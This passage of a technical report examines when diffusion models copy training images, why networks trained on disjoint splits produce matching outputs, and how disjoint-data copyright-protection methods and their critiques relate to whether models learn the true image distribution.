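The smallest training set contained about 6.3 million pixel values, and the network had roughly 80 parameters for each one, so a lack of capacity does not explain why it made new images. It learned to make them before it eventually memorised the set.

### Why copying takes longer with more images

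Repetition could explain the delay, if a network memorises any image it has seen often enough. Bonnaire and colleagues trained in batches of up to 512, and copying began after 300 steps per training image. By then the network had seen each image about 154,000 times, regardless of how many images were in the training set.

To test whether the timing of copying depends on how often each image is repeated, one experiment used the whole training set at every step, for sets of N = 128 to 512 images. After a given number of steps, every network had therefore seen each of its images equally often. If repetition were the cause, copying would have begun at the same step for every N, but the number of steps before it began still grew in proportion to N.

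The averaging in the training loss is a better explanation. Some changes to a denoiser, such as learning where eyes usually are, reduce the error on nearly every image. A change that only pulls noisy versions of one photograph back towards that photograph affects 1/N of the average, where N is the number of training images. Gradient descent makes changes of this second kind more slowly because they contribute little to the gradient.

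In simple models, the remaining error of each learned pattern shrinks as exp(−λτ), where τ is training time and λ is the pattern's learning rate. Suppose λ is 1 for a pattern that all N training images share and 1/N for a pattern specific to one image. If N = 1,000, then at τ = 5 less than 1 per cent of the error remains for the shared pattern, but 99.5 per cent remains for the image-specific one. The image-specific pattern takes a thousand times as long to learn equally well.

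Favero and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a method simple enough to analyse exactly. At low noise, the time needed to fit the details around single training images is at least proportional to N/σ^ν, where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. Bonnaire and colleagues derive a similar separation between two timescales for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Neither proof covers a full UNet, but both predict the proportionality found in the experiments.

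Other training choices change both the time to good images and the time to copying. Doubling the width of the UNet halved both, so the value of N at which they coincide hardly changed. On artificial data, the Adam optimiser needed far fewer steps than plain gradient descent, but the time to copying was still proportional to N. The figure of 300 steps per image is therefore specific to one network and one optimiser.

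Bonnaire and colleagues also expect that, for a given network, copying never begins if N is large enough, because the network cannot represent the exact minimiser for so many images. They have not found this limit for UNets. In the original face experiment, the networks trained on 100,000 faces took about 195,000 steps, or about two per image. The published results do not show whether their agreement would be permanent or would end after much longer training.

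### Agreement from small training sets

Favero and colleagues also trained two networks on disjoint sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and repeatedly sampled from both during training, using the same starting and injected noise. The networks made nearly identical images until copying began. Their outputs then steadily grew less alike, and each network's came to resemble its own training images.

Models trained on only 500 or 1,024 images each can therefore agree before they have trained long enough to copy, which is consistent with the copying that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found in small sets. The two butterfly models that Emmerling and colleagues trained on 500 images each are probably an example. At 300 steps per image, copying would begin after 150,000 steps, and these models trained for at most 25,000, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. A threshold in training-set size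 N is hard to interpret without knowing how long the networks trained.

Models can also agree early in training when they have learned only a rough approximation of the data. Some of the matching faces from the networks trained on 2,048 images were not coherent faces. Favero and colleagues studied this with strings of symbols generated by five levels of rules, where learning all the rules takes about 10,000 examples. Two models trained on disjoint sets of 1,024 strings gave similar predictions until they began to copy, but by then they had learned only the lower-level rules. The strings they generated were correct in short stretches but broke the rules that govern the whole string.

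### Agreement peaks before test error is lowest

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that networks can start drifting towards their own training images well before the error on held-out images is lowest. Stopping training at that lowest point, the precaution these results suggest, can therefore be too late to prevent the drift.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained 15 UNets on different sets of 1,024 CelebA faces, again in greyscale at 32×32 pixels. Each network made 5,000 passes through its set. At checkpoints during training, they generated 512 images from each network, using the same starting and injected noise across networks. They standardised the images and computed the cosine distance between matching outputs for all 105 pairs of networks.

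The average distance fell until about 620 passes and then rose, while test error kept falling until about 1,333 passes. At 620 passes, the two networks in a typical pair generated nearly the same face from each noise sample. At 1,333, the faces in some pairs were visibly different, and some faces had features much like those of the closest photograph in the network's own training set. Even so, fewer than one output in a thousand, on average, counted as a copy under the one-third rule.

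Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this stage "biased generalization", where "biased" means pulled towards the training images. Model bias is a different quantity, and it seems to fall during this stage while model variance rises.

A small calculation shows how test error can improve at the same time. Suppose a fine feature has a true value of 1, and each training set gives an estimate of it whose error has mean 0 and variance 0.25. Early in training, the network outputs 0 for this feature. Later it outputs a fraction *a* of the estimate from its training set, and *a* grows as training continues. Its expected squared error is (1 − a)² + 0.25a², and the expected squared difference between two networks with independent training sets is 0.5a².

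| Share a of the estimate | Expected squared error | Expected squared difference between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The error is lowest at a = 0.8, but the distance between the networks has been growing since a = 0. If the feature were easier to estimate, with an error variance of 0.001 instead of 0.25, the networks could learn it almost fully and barely disagree. In real networks the distance falls at first, probably because they start with different random weights and still have the easy features to learn.

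Two networks can also make unrelated mistakes in fine detail, so a growing distance alone would not prove that they are drawn to their training images. The test on noisy photographs is better evidence. Up to the point of closest agreement, the two networks' predictions differed by the same amount on photographs from one training set as on photographs neither network had seen. After that point they differed more on the training photographs, and the gap was clear by the time test error was lowest. The gap was smaller at high noise, where the input contains little information about which photograph it came from.

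Favero and colleagues found that agreement lasted until about when training and test error separate. But they followed only one pair of networks, and pairs vary a lot, so they could easily have missed an earlier, smaller rise. For real images, Garnier-Brun and colleagues' evidence also covers only small faces and one value of N. They did not test large models, and their distances cannot detect a resemblance in content that does not show up in the pixels.

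### Sequences with a known answer

Garnier-Brun and colleagues repeated the analysis on artificial sequences for which they could compute the correct denoiser. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, which splits into two. Each new symbol then splits in the same way, giving 16 symbols after four rounds. There are six kinds of symbol, and each can split into any of four pairs, some more often than others. No two kinds share a pair, so if A can split into BC, no other kind can. The rules allow 6 × 4¹⁵ sequences, or about 6.4 billion.

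Two neighbouring symbols with the same parent are closely related, whereas symbols at opposite ends of the sequence are related only through the first symbol. An algorithm called belief propagation computes the best possible denoiser exactly by passing probabilities up and down this tree of ancestors. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also obtained a series of simpler denoisers by removing the relationships created at the highest levels. These denoisers handle short blocks of symbols correctly but ignore how distant blocks are related.

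They then trained transformers on 5,000, 12,000 or 70,000 sequences. During training, the transformers resembled the simplest denoisers first and the more complete ones later. With 12,000 sequences, they most closely matched the denoiser that leaves out only the highest level, and with 5,000, the one that leaves out the top two. In both cases, transformers trained on disjoint sets began to disagree after this closest match, while still getting nearer to the exact denoiser. With 70,000 sequences, they came close to the exact denoiser, and the pull towards the training data was negligible.

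Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that the coarse features a network learns do not depend on its sample, but the fine ones do. Any large sample contains enough examples of the simple patterns to lead to the same answer. If a sample does not fully determine a pattern, the network can still improve by approximating it from the sequences it has, but another sample would give a different approximation. In these sequences, the long-range features are learned late and depend on the sample.

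Another test added noise to a sequence and had the transformer denoise it. When the samples from a model trained on 12,000 sequences were least biased, the model recovered training sequences and new sequences equally well, relative to the exact denoiser. By the time test error was lowest, it had become better at recovering both kinds but recovered training sequences more often than new ones, so generalisation and a pull towards the training data had increased together.

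The exact denoiser also helps explain why test error does not reveal the pull. Garnier-Brun and colleagues split the loss into one part that measures how well the network matches the exact denoiser and another that measures misplaced confidence in particular sequences. On new sequences, the second part averages to zero because confidence in the wrong details lowers the loss as often as it raises it. On the training sequences, the second part can keep falling, and it fell markedly during the biased stage.

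The effect can also occur without a neural network. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also built a model without any training, by spreading probability around each training sequence and gradually concentrating it. Its test error was still falling after its samples had become unusually close to the training sequences.

### What a matching output rules out

Suppose network A trained on a certain photograph and network B did not. If both turn the same noise into the same picture, the photograph was not needed to make that picture, because B made it without the photograph. With disjoint splits, the same is true of every training image, because each one was missing from one network's training data.

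Unlike a search for similar training images, this argument does not require a rule for how close an output must be to a training image to count as a copy. It does require deciding when two outputs are the same, and it rules out copying only for the features they share. During the biased stage, for example, two networks might generate the same pose and lighting but copy the shape of the mouth from different photographs, and the matching pose would not be evidence that the mouth was new.

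A network can also copy an image even when that particular image isn't needed to produce the output, if near-duplicates of it remain in both splits. Removing near-duplicate photographs does not eliminate this risk, because the same poster might hang in hundreds of otherwise dissimilar bedrooms, and both networks could learn to reproduce it.

Averages over many outputs can hide copies as well. Suppose one output in a thousand is a copy with zero similarity to the other network's output, and all the other pairs have a similarity of 0.95. The average is still 0.949. A test with 512 noises has a 60 per cent chance of producing no such copy. Copies are easier to miss in text-to-image models, where they may appear only for certain prompts.

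If the two outputs differ, the comparison alone does not show whether either is a copy, so the next step is to compare each output with the closest images in both splits.

The experiment tests two models, each trained on half of the collection. A model trained on the whole collection might copy images that neither of them copied, so a developer who wants to release such a model needs a separate comparison for it.

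### A copyright method built on disjoint data

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this reasoning into a method for preventing copies. For each copyrighted work, they consider a "safe" model that trained without access to it. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every copyrighted work,

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y|x)

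The safe model could still produce something like the work by accident. If the chance of that is tiny and k is small, the chance that p does so is tiny too, even if p was trained on the work.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into halves so that each work appears in only one of them. They train a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. Whatever the work, at least one of the two is safe for it. The combined model is

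p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the minima over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is never larger than q₁ or q₂, so p is at most 1/Z(x) times either of them. The condition therefore holds for that prompt with k = log₂(1/Z(x)).

Suppose each half-model copies its own copyrighted image half of the time, never produces the other's, and otherwise draws from the same distribution of new images. Taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities for each image removes both copies and keeps the new images, with Z = 1/2 and k = 1. If the two models had no outputs in common, Z would be zero and nothing would be left to generate. The method thus relies on models trained on disjoint data agreeing about how probable each output is, but they don't have to produce the same picture from the same noise.

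Computing the minimum over all possible images is impractical for a diffusion model, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version that draws an image from a model trained on all the data and rejects it if its probability under that model is more than 2^k times its probability under either half-model. If the method accepts a share ν of the images, the bound rises to k + log₂(1/ν).

They tried this on CIFAR-10 after adding many copies of two extra images, one to each half of the training set. The copies made up about 2 per cent of the full set. The model trained on everything reproduced both images, and each half-model reproduced the one it had seen. With k = 500, the method rejected 3.5 per cent of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. By the rule of three, zero copies in 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 per cent.

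The formal bound is much weaker than this result, allowing an output to be up to 2⁵⁰¹ times as probable as under the safe model. Vyas and colleagues argue that this may still be enough, because a safe model would have a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰ of generating any particular CIFAR-10 image exactly. Their estimate covers only exact reproduction. Images that differ from the original by a few grey levels are far more numerous, so the chance of producing one of them is larger.

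In the same experiment, some months before Kadkhodaie and colleagues reported their results on faces, the two half-models made similar but not identical images from the same noise. Vyas and colleagues had deliberately encouraged this similarity by training both models with the same random noise, so the result is weaker evidence of spontaneous agreement than the later experiments.

The guarantee covers the chance that one response to one prompt resembles a work that at least one half-model never saw. It does not protect privacy or settle whether training on the work was lawful. A work that appears in several training images can also end up in both halves, in which case the guarantee does not apply. Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that appear in up to m images by dividing the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part does not contain the work.

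Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still reproduce training data word for word. In one construction, the user's prompt contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose q₁ always outputs the work in response to this prompt, while q₂, which was not trained on the work, gives it a probability of one in a billion. The minimum is then zero for every output except the work, and dividing by Z raises the work's probability from one in a billion to 1. The theorem still holds, but k is about 30 for this prompt, so the bound allows an increase by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, which is too loose to protect anything.

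In another construction, each answer reveals a little about the training data, so a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct all of it, however small k is. Cohen designed these models for the proof and accepts that the method may give useful protection in many ordinary settings. Cohen also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who used repeated attempts to make a protected image generator reproduce a chosen work. Their version of the method differed from the original, which leaves some doubt about the result.

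Cohen considers the sharpest legal objection to be Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's point that someone who copies a work from its owner has no defence just because they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Similarly, matching outputs show that a training image was unnecessary, but not whether the model used it.

Cohen proposes a stricter standard that considers everything a user does with a model, including repeated prompts. A user who would be very unlikely to copy a work with a model trained without it must also be unlikely to copy it with the real model. Cohen proves that differentially private training, which limits how much any single training item can affect the model, meets this standard if no copyrighted work contributes to more than one item. Cohen thinks a dataset of tens of thousands of items could satisfy that condition, at some expense, but calls satisfying it "hopeless"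 for the data used to pre-train large models.

Similar difficulties appear in 2026 work on language models. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) cites findings by Segal and colleagues that guarantees of this type can be numerically uninformative and that models protected in this way can leak training data. In its own comparison, the rejection method did worse than choosing the best of 64 outputs from a single safe model at the same level of guarantee. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) still has to assume that at least one model never saw a sensitive example or its equivalent. It cites experiments in which protection still worked with up to 33 per cent of the data overlapping, but leaves near-duplicates as an open problem and suggests putting similar examples in the same part of the split.

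## Does agreement show that the models have learned the true distribution?

Two networks trained on disjoint splits may agree because both have learned the true distribution or because both make the same error. Agreement shows that model variance is low but does not measure model bias.

Two denoisers can agree almost perfectly without having learned the true distribution. If each always returns the average face of its training set, every starting noise leads to the same blurred face. When pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages of two splits of 100,000 faces differ by only about 0.001 per pixel, or a third of a grey level in an 8-bit image.

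This failure would be obvious in the samples, but smaller shared errors are harder to see. Suppose 6 per cent of the faces in the source wear glasses, but only 3 per cent of the faces from each network do. Every generated face could still look fine and match the other network's face from the same noise. Trained networks do make systematic errors. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 images produced faces too close to the average, and the network trained on disks kept ripples that the best denoiser would have removed. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat the quality of generated faces as a sign of low model bias, but add that good-looking samples do not guarantee it.

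### From denoising error to distribution error

The bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's shows what agreement leaves out. Its derivation starts from a result by Song and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that the divergence is at most

∫ E‖true score − learned score‖² σ dσ

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the noisy image y and leaves (f*(y) − f(y))/σ², where f is the network and f* is the best possible denoiser. Squaring this gives a factor of σ⁻⁴. The error of f* is uncorrelated with any function of y, so the average of ‖f*(y) − f(y)‖² equals MSE(f) − MSE(f*), the network's excess denoising error. Multiplying by σ changes the factor to σ⁻³, and integrating the excess error times σ⁻³ over σ gives the bound from the start of the report.

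Now let f̄ be the average of the learned denoisers over all the training sets that could have been drawn. At each noise level, the average excess error splits into two parts:

E‖f − f*‖² = E‖f̄ − f*‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

The part with f̄ − f* comes from model bias, and the part with f − f̄ is model variance. Comparing two networks estimates the variance but not the bias, which could be any size. For example, a denoiser that always returns the average face has tiny model variance, but its excess error approaches the full variance of the faces as σ goes to zero, so the integral is infinite.

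Researchers cannot compute the excess for photographs, because nobody knows MSE(f*). They can prove that a network is not optimal by finding a better one, but failing to find one does not prove that the network is optimal.

Small errors also add up across noise levels. Suppose the excess is 1 per cent of the noise power at every σ from 0.01 to 0.1. For an image of 6,400 pixels, this range alone adds 0.01 × 6,400 × ln 10, or about 147, to the bound. If the divergence were that large, real faces would typically be about 10⁶⁴ times less probable under the model than under the true distribution. A network could therefore denoise very well and still be far from the true distribution by this measure.

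### Tests with a known answer

Artificial data avoid the problem, because researchers can calculate the correct score. Zhang and colleagues used a mixture of low-rank Gaussians, in which each class of data is a bell-shaped cloud confined to a flat subspace through the origin. If the columns of Uᵢ are perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning the subspace of class i, the best denoiser is

f*(y) = Σᵢ πᵢ(y) UᵢUᵢᵀy / (1 + σ²)

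The optimal denoiser projects the noisy point y onto each class's subspace, shrinks each projection, and adds them together, weighting each by πᵢ(y), the probability that y came from class i. With two classes, one on the horizontal axis and one on the vertical, it turns the point (2, 0.1) at σ = 0.5 into about (1.60, 0.00). A linear denoiser, which uses only the covariance, returns (1.33, 0.07), which is on neither axis, so the test requires learning more than the covariance.

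Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on samples of different sizes and measured the distance between its score and the correct score. The distance fell as the sample grew, for each subspace dimension they tried. This is direct evidence about accuracy, because the distance includes bias as well as variance. But photographs do not lie on a few flat subspaces, and a network that can learn this mixture may still miss curved or more varied structure.

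Their other test used realistic images. They treated a trained diffusion model as the true distribution and trained a second model on images it generated. Given the same noise, the two models had a reproducibility score of 0.80, somewhat above the lowest score of 0.7 among the seven CIFAR-10 models.

Matching images limit how far apart two distributions can be. If the teacher and student usually produce nearly the same image from the same noise, small changes to most of the teacher's images and larger changes to the rest would turn its distribution into the student's. The teacher's distribution is the correct answer here, so agreement is evidence that the student is accurate. For two networks trained on disjoint splits of photographs, the same argument shows only that their distributions are close to each other.

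Using a diffusion model as the source weakens the test. The teacher's images may already lack details that such networks tend to miss, in which case the test cannot show whether the student would miss them too. The teacher's distribution should also be unusually easy to learn for a student with the same inductive bias.

Training on a model's outputs lets researchers measure bias and variance separately. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) measured both for several network architectures, with 65,536 training images each. As the networks became more complex, bias fell and variance rose, so total error was lowest at intermediate complexity. The simplest networks would agree best across training sets but have the largest bias, so choosing an architecture by agreement alone could favour one with higher total error.

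Pavlova and Wei found clearer failures with two-dimensional data. They made three artificial distributions, each with 100,000 training points, and trained networks with the same three objectives they had used on faces.

| Distribution | Network trained to output the clean point | Networks trained to output the score |
|---|---|---|
| Well-separated round clusters | Accurate | Accurate |
| Long, thin clusters | Inaccurate, especially far from the centres | Much more accurate |
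| Twelve long clusters arranged in a spiral | Paths cut across the spiral | Paths cut across the spiral |

The sampling paths still reached regions where data were common, but often by the wrong route. A hundred thousand points are plenty in two dimensions, so the errors are more likely to come from model bias or incomplete training than from an unrepresentative sample. Pavlova and Wei conclude that current models are unlikely to have learned the local structure of CelebA accurately, since faces must be more complicated than a spiral.

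An inaccurate score on two-dimensional data may not imply an inaccurate score on images. A network for images can exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels and the repetition of small patches, but a point with two coordinates has neither. Fewer dimensions do not make a problem easier for a network designed for a different kind of data. The result does show that a simple training loss and plenty of data do not guarantee an accurate score.

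Pavlova and Wei also trained pairs of models on separate samples from distributions in 100 dimensions. The two models in a pair differed most on round clusters, which had been the easiest to learn in two dimensions, and least on long, thin ones. The comparison between the two-dimensional and 100-dimensional results is loose, because the distances depend on the scale of the data and the 100-dimensional test did not measure the score error. Even so, models do not necessarily agree best on the data they learn most accurately.

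### Do the models assign the same probabilities?

A score gives the slope of the log probability but not its value. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained networks to estimate the value. Their method fits both the slope with respect to the image, as in ordinary denoising, and the slope with respect to the noise variance.

They use a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, to show why the noise slope is needed. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the samples lie close to two spherical shells, with radii of about 32 and 126 and almost no samples in between. A network trained only on the image slopes learned them accurately where there were data, but its relative probabilities for the two shells were wrong and depended on its random initial weights. Adding the noise slope fixed this, because the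 clouds merge at high noise and the network can follow the log probability from one to the other. Models that agree on scores may therefore still disagree on probabilities, so agreement on probabilities has to be tested separately.

Guth and colleagues ran that test on 64×64 ImageNet images. They trained two networks on disjoint splits and compared the log probabilities that both assigned to each training image from either split. The values were very different when the splits were small, but nearly identical when each split had 100,000 images. The networks needed more data to agree on high-probability images, which typically showed small objects on blank backgrounds.

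"Nearly identical" here describes log probabilities, which Guth and colleagues measure in decibels per dimension. A difference of 10 on this scale means a factor of ten in probability for every pixel value. They estimate the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which is small compared with the typical difference of 10 between images. For a greyscale image with 4,096 pixels, however, an error of 0.1 decibels per dimension changes the image's probability by a factor of about 10⁴¹.

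This precision is too low to show how often each kind of image occurs. Suppose a class of images has frequency F and fills a volume V evenly. Its log probability density is log F − log V, and V scales as the class's width raised to the power of the number of dimensions. A class nine times as common as another has nine times the density if their volumes are equal. But if it is also 1 per cent wider in each of 4,096 dimensions, its density falls by a factor of about 10¹⁸, which far outweighs the ninefold difference in frequency. Guth and colleagues estimate that recovering frequencies to within 10 per cent would require a precision of about 0.0002 decibels per dimension, 500 times finer than they achieved.

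Frequencies are easier to check by counting. If 3 per cent of 10,000 generated faces have glasses but 6 per cent of the held-out photographs do, we can tell that the model is wrong without knowing the full distribution. Campagne's comparison of real and generated galaxies was a test of this kind. A model that matches the frequency of glasses may still get the frequency of hats wrong, or of people who wear both.

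Guth and colleagues warn that their two models could agree and still be biased. They are somewhat reassured by a low average negative log probability on test images, 3.36 bits per dimension, which is comparable to that of the best published models. This number is the entropy of the source plus the divergence between the source and the model. The entropy of photographs is unknown, so we cannot tell how much of the total is divergence, which is the model's error. An error of only 0.1 bits per dimension would add up to about 1,200 bits for one colour image. The number is also an estimate, not a strict bound, and differences in image preparation and calculation can change such figures by 0.5 bits per dimension or more.

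### The right shape with the wrong frequencies

In *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) explain how a model could learn what faces look like without learning how common each kind of face is. They assume that the data lie on a manifold, a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. At low noise, the score then has a large part that points back to the surface and a much smaller part that depends on how the data are spread along it.

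Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with a bell-shaped density of standard deviation 1. At σ = 0.01, a noisy point at (1, 0.01) has a vertical score of −0.01/0.01², or −100. Its horizontal score, which comes from the density, is only about −1. An error of 5 in each direction would barely change the pull towards the axis but would hide the information about the density.

Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for a sampler that injects noise until σ reaches a fixed level and is deterministic afterwards. They require an accurate score above that level but only a coarse one below it. The accurate score is relatively easy to obtain because a heavily blurred training set closely approximates the equally blurred source. The squared distance between the two shrinks as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Below the fixed level, the sampler moves each noisy point approximately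 to the nearest point on the surface.

The model's output is then close to the result of adding a fixed amount of noise to the true data and projecting the noisy points back onto the surface. This differs from the true distribution. For example, if 90 per cent of the data is spread evenly over one half of a closed loop and 10 per cent over the other, the noise moves points across the borders between the halves and makes the density just inside the sparse half about five times too high. Every generated point still lies on the loop. The amount of noise does not shrink as N grows, so more data would not remove the distortion if the score stayed coarse.

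The theorem instead guarantees coverage, meaning that the model gives every small region of the surface at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The guarantee holds for regions of size about N^(−β/(4k)), where β measures the smoothness of the surface and k is its dimension. The N training images leave gaps of size about N^(−1/k). With N = 100,000, k = 20 and β = 20, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regions have size 0.06 and the gaps 0.56. The model can therefore fill the gaps with new images, provided that β is greater than 4.

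Two networks trained on disjoint splits would learn nearly the same surface and, at high noise, nearly the same blurred distribution, so shared noise should lead them to similar images. Both could then be wrong in the same way about how often each kind of image occurs. Shen and colleagues did not test pairs of models, but point out that their coarse condition can hold equally well for two very different distributions on the same surface. The theorem shows that real networks could be this coarse and still produce new, realistic images, but it does not show that they are.

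The proof also assumes much of the network behaviour it needs, because it considers only low-noise scores that point towards some smooth surface of known dimension. Shen and colleagues call this arguably the most important restriction in their framework. They support it with experiments in which the learned score aligned with the direction to the surface early in training, before copying began.

The assumption of a single surface is doubtful for photographs. Guth and colleagues estimated how many directions an image can vary in at a given noise level. Over a wide range of noise levels, some images could vary in nearly all 4,096 dimensions, while others could vary in far fewer. However, these estimates come from a trained denoiser, and any excess denoising error, like that of the network trained on disks, inflates them. The measurements therefore weaken the case for one thin surface but do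 not rule it out.

### The true distribution of what?

Even two unbiased models would have learned only the distribution from which both splits were drawn. Both halves of CelebA contain celebrities, chosen by the same people, cropped the same way and filtered for near-duplicates by the same method. Splitting the data at random protects against accidents of sampling, but leaves any skew in the collection in both halves. If 80 per cent of the photographs show a smile, two splits of 100,000 will both be within a fraction of a percentage point of that figure. The networks can agree on it even if most people smile far less often outside publicity photographs.

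The source also includes how the images were prepared. ImageNet exists in two versions at 64×64 pixels, one of which was made by smoothing the photographs before shrinking them. Guth and colleagues report that this choice changes the average negative log probability by about 0.3 bits per dimension, or about 3,700 bits per colour image. Two networks trained on separate halves of one version could therefore agree perfectly with each other and both be wrong about the other version.

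Splitting CelebA so that no person appears in both halves would test whether the networks still agree when they are trained on different people. To test whether agreement extends beyond CelebA, researchers could train one network on CelebA and another on FFHQ, with identical cropping, and compare their agreement with that between networks trained on two halves of CelebA. High agreement would still need to be interpreted carefully, because models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 made similar pictures even though the two datasets come from different distributions.
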